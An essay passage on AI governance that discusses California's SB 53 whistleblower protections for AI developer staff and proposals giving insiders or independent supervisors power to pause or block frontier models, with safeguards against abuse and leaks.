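California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some employees of AI developers protection that their employers cannot withdraw. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for warning the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law's safety rules or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give each person who reports through it monthly updates on the investigation.

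The law also helps employees in court. An employee who sues has to show that the warning contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment without the warning. That would be difficult for an employer with a vague reason for a dismissal.

But SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not have qualified. The law's list of protected recipients also doesn't include journalists or outside safety groups. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed were safety staff, but they say two of the disputes were about conversations with outside organizations, which SB 53 may not protect. Other California laws protect employees more broadly when they report illegal acts, but a company can do something dangerous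 without breaking any law.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that California's governor requested before SB 53 passed, recommended whistleblower protection as a way to increase transparency, alongside outside evaluations and the publication of safety information. SB 53 makes it safer for an insider to bring evidence to an attorney general, who may then find a legal reason to act, but it does not give that official a general power to block a dangerous model.

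### Should insiders have this power?

Nobody elected the employees of AI companies. If a few hundred researchers could block a model that millions of people wanted to use, they would replace one unaccountable group with another. This is a good argument against giving staff a permanent veto, but a much weaker one against staff using their leverage to win a veto for a public agency. According to The Decoder, Amodei called in June 2026 for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as US regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. Employees who pressed their company to support a law creating such an agency would not gain a vote themselves. The supervisor in *Who Can Say No?* only partly answers the objection about accountability, because voters would have no say over who held the power until a law created such a supervisor.

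Some insiders may also want control for themselves, and Anthropic's founders gained it by leaving OpenAI. A power to stop work is narrower than a power to run it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to the power of Rome's tribunes, who could forbid an action but not govern. It can still be abused, since halting one company's model helps its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose giving supervisors fixed terms, making them declare their interests and imposing a waiting period before anyone moves between the supervisor's team and the laboratory's payroll. Only the independent body could extend an emergency stop, and the laboratory would have a fast right of appeal.

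Hastings-Woodhouse addresses a related risk, that an employee might use safety as a pretext to sabotage a project. Her plan would require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour, which would limit the damage one malicious person could do. A more cautious version would let staff request a pause but leave the decision to a compliance team. She points out that this might be too slow if a model could become dangerous within minutes. Experts disagree about whether that could happen, so the choice depends on whether a malicious pause or a late one would be worse.

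Leaks are a more practical worry. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest logging every file a reviewer opens, giving each reviewer access only to what their role requires, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a secure room. These measures should reduce the risk considerably, but each restriction also makes it easier for a company to hide problems. The supervisor proposal would make companies record and publish every limit on access, and Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits on its own work. None of this stops leaks by employees, who already know the secrets. A dissent channel that changed decisions would probably prevent more of these leaks than another confidentiality rule,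 because employees would have less reason to go to a reporter.

Pressure from insiders can also lead leaders to tighten control. Google made organizing harder after the Maven protest, and Zhao Ziyang's defiance in 1989 left China's hardliners in charge. An anonymous surrogate, like the NRC's, lets an individual object without a public fight, but it doesn't help a group bargain. Quiet negotiation did not work for DeepMind's founders either.

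Insiders may do better to offer the leaders something, as successful pacts did. An agreement that takes effect only when several laboratories have signed would protect an executive from falling behind competitors, which is the reason executives most often give for not slowing down. *Who Can Say No?* also contains something close to a guarantee for the people who give up power. A record would name the person responsible for each important decision, but reviewers would judge how that person reached the decision, not how it turned out. If things went wrong, an executive who had answered a warning in writing and made a reasonable choice would have a defense, unlike one who had ignored the warning.
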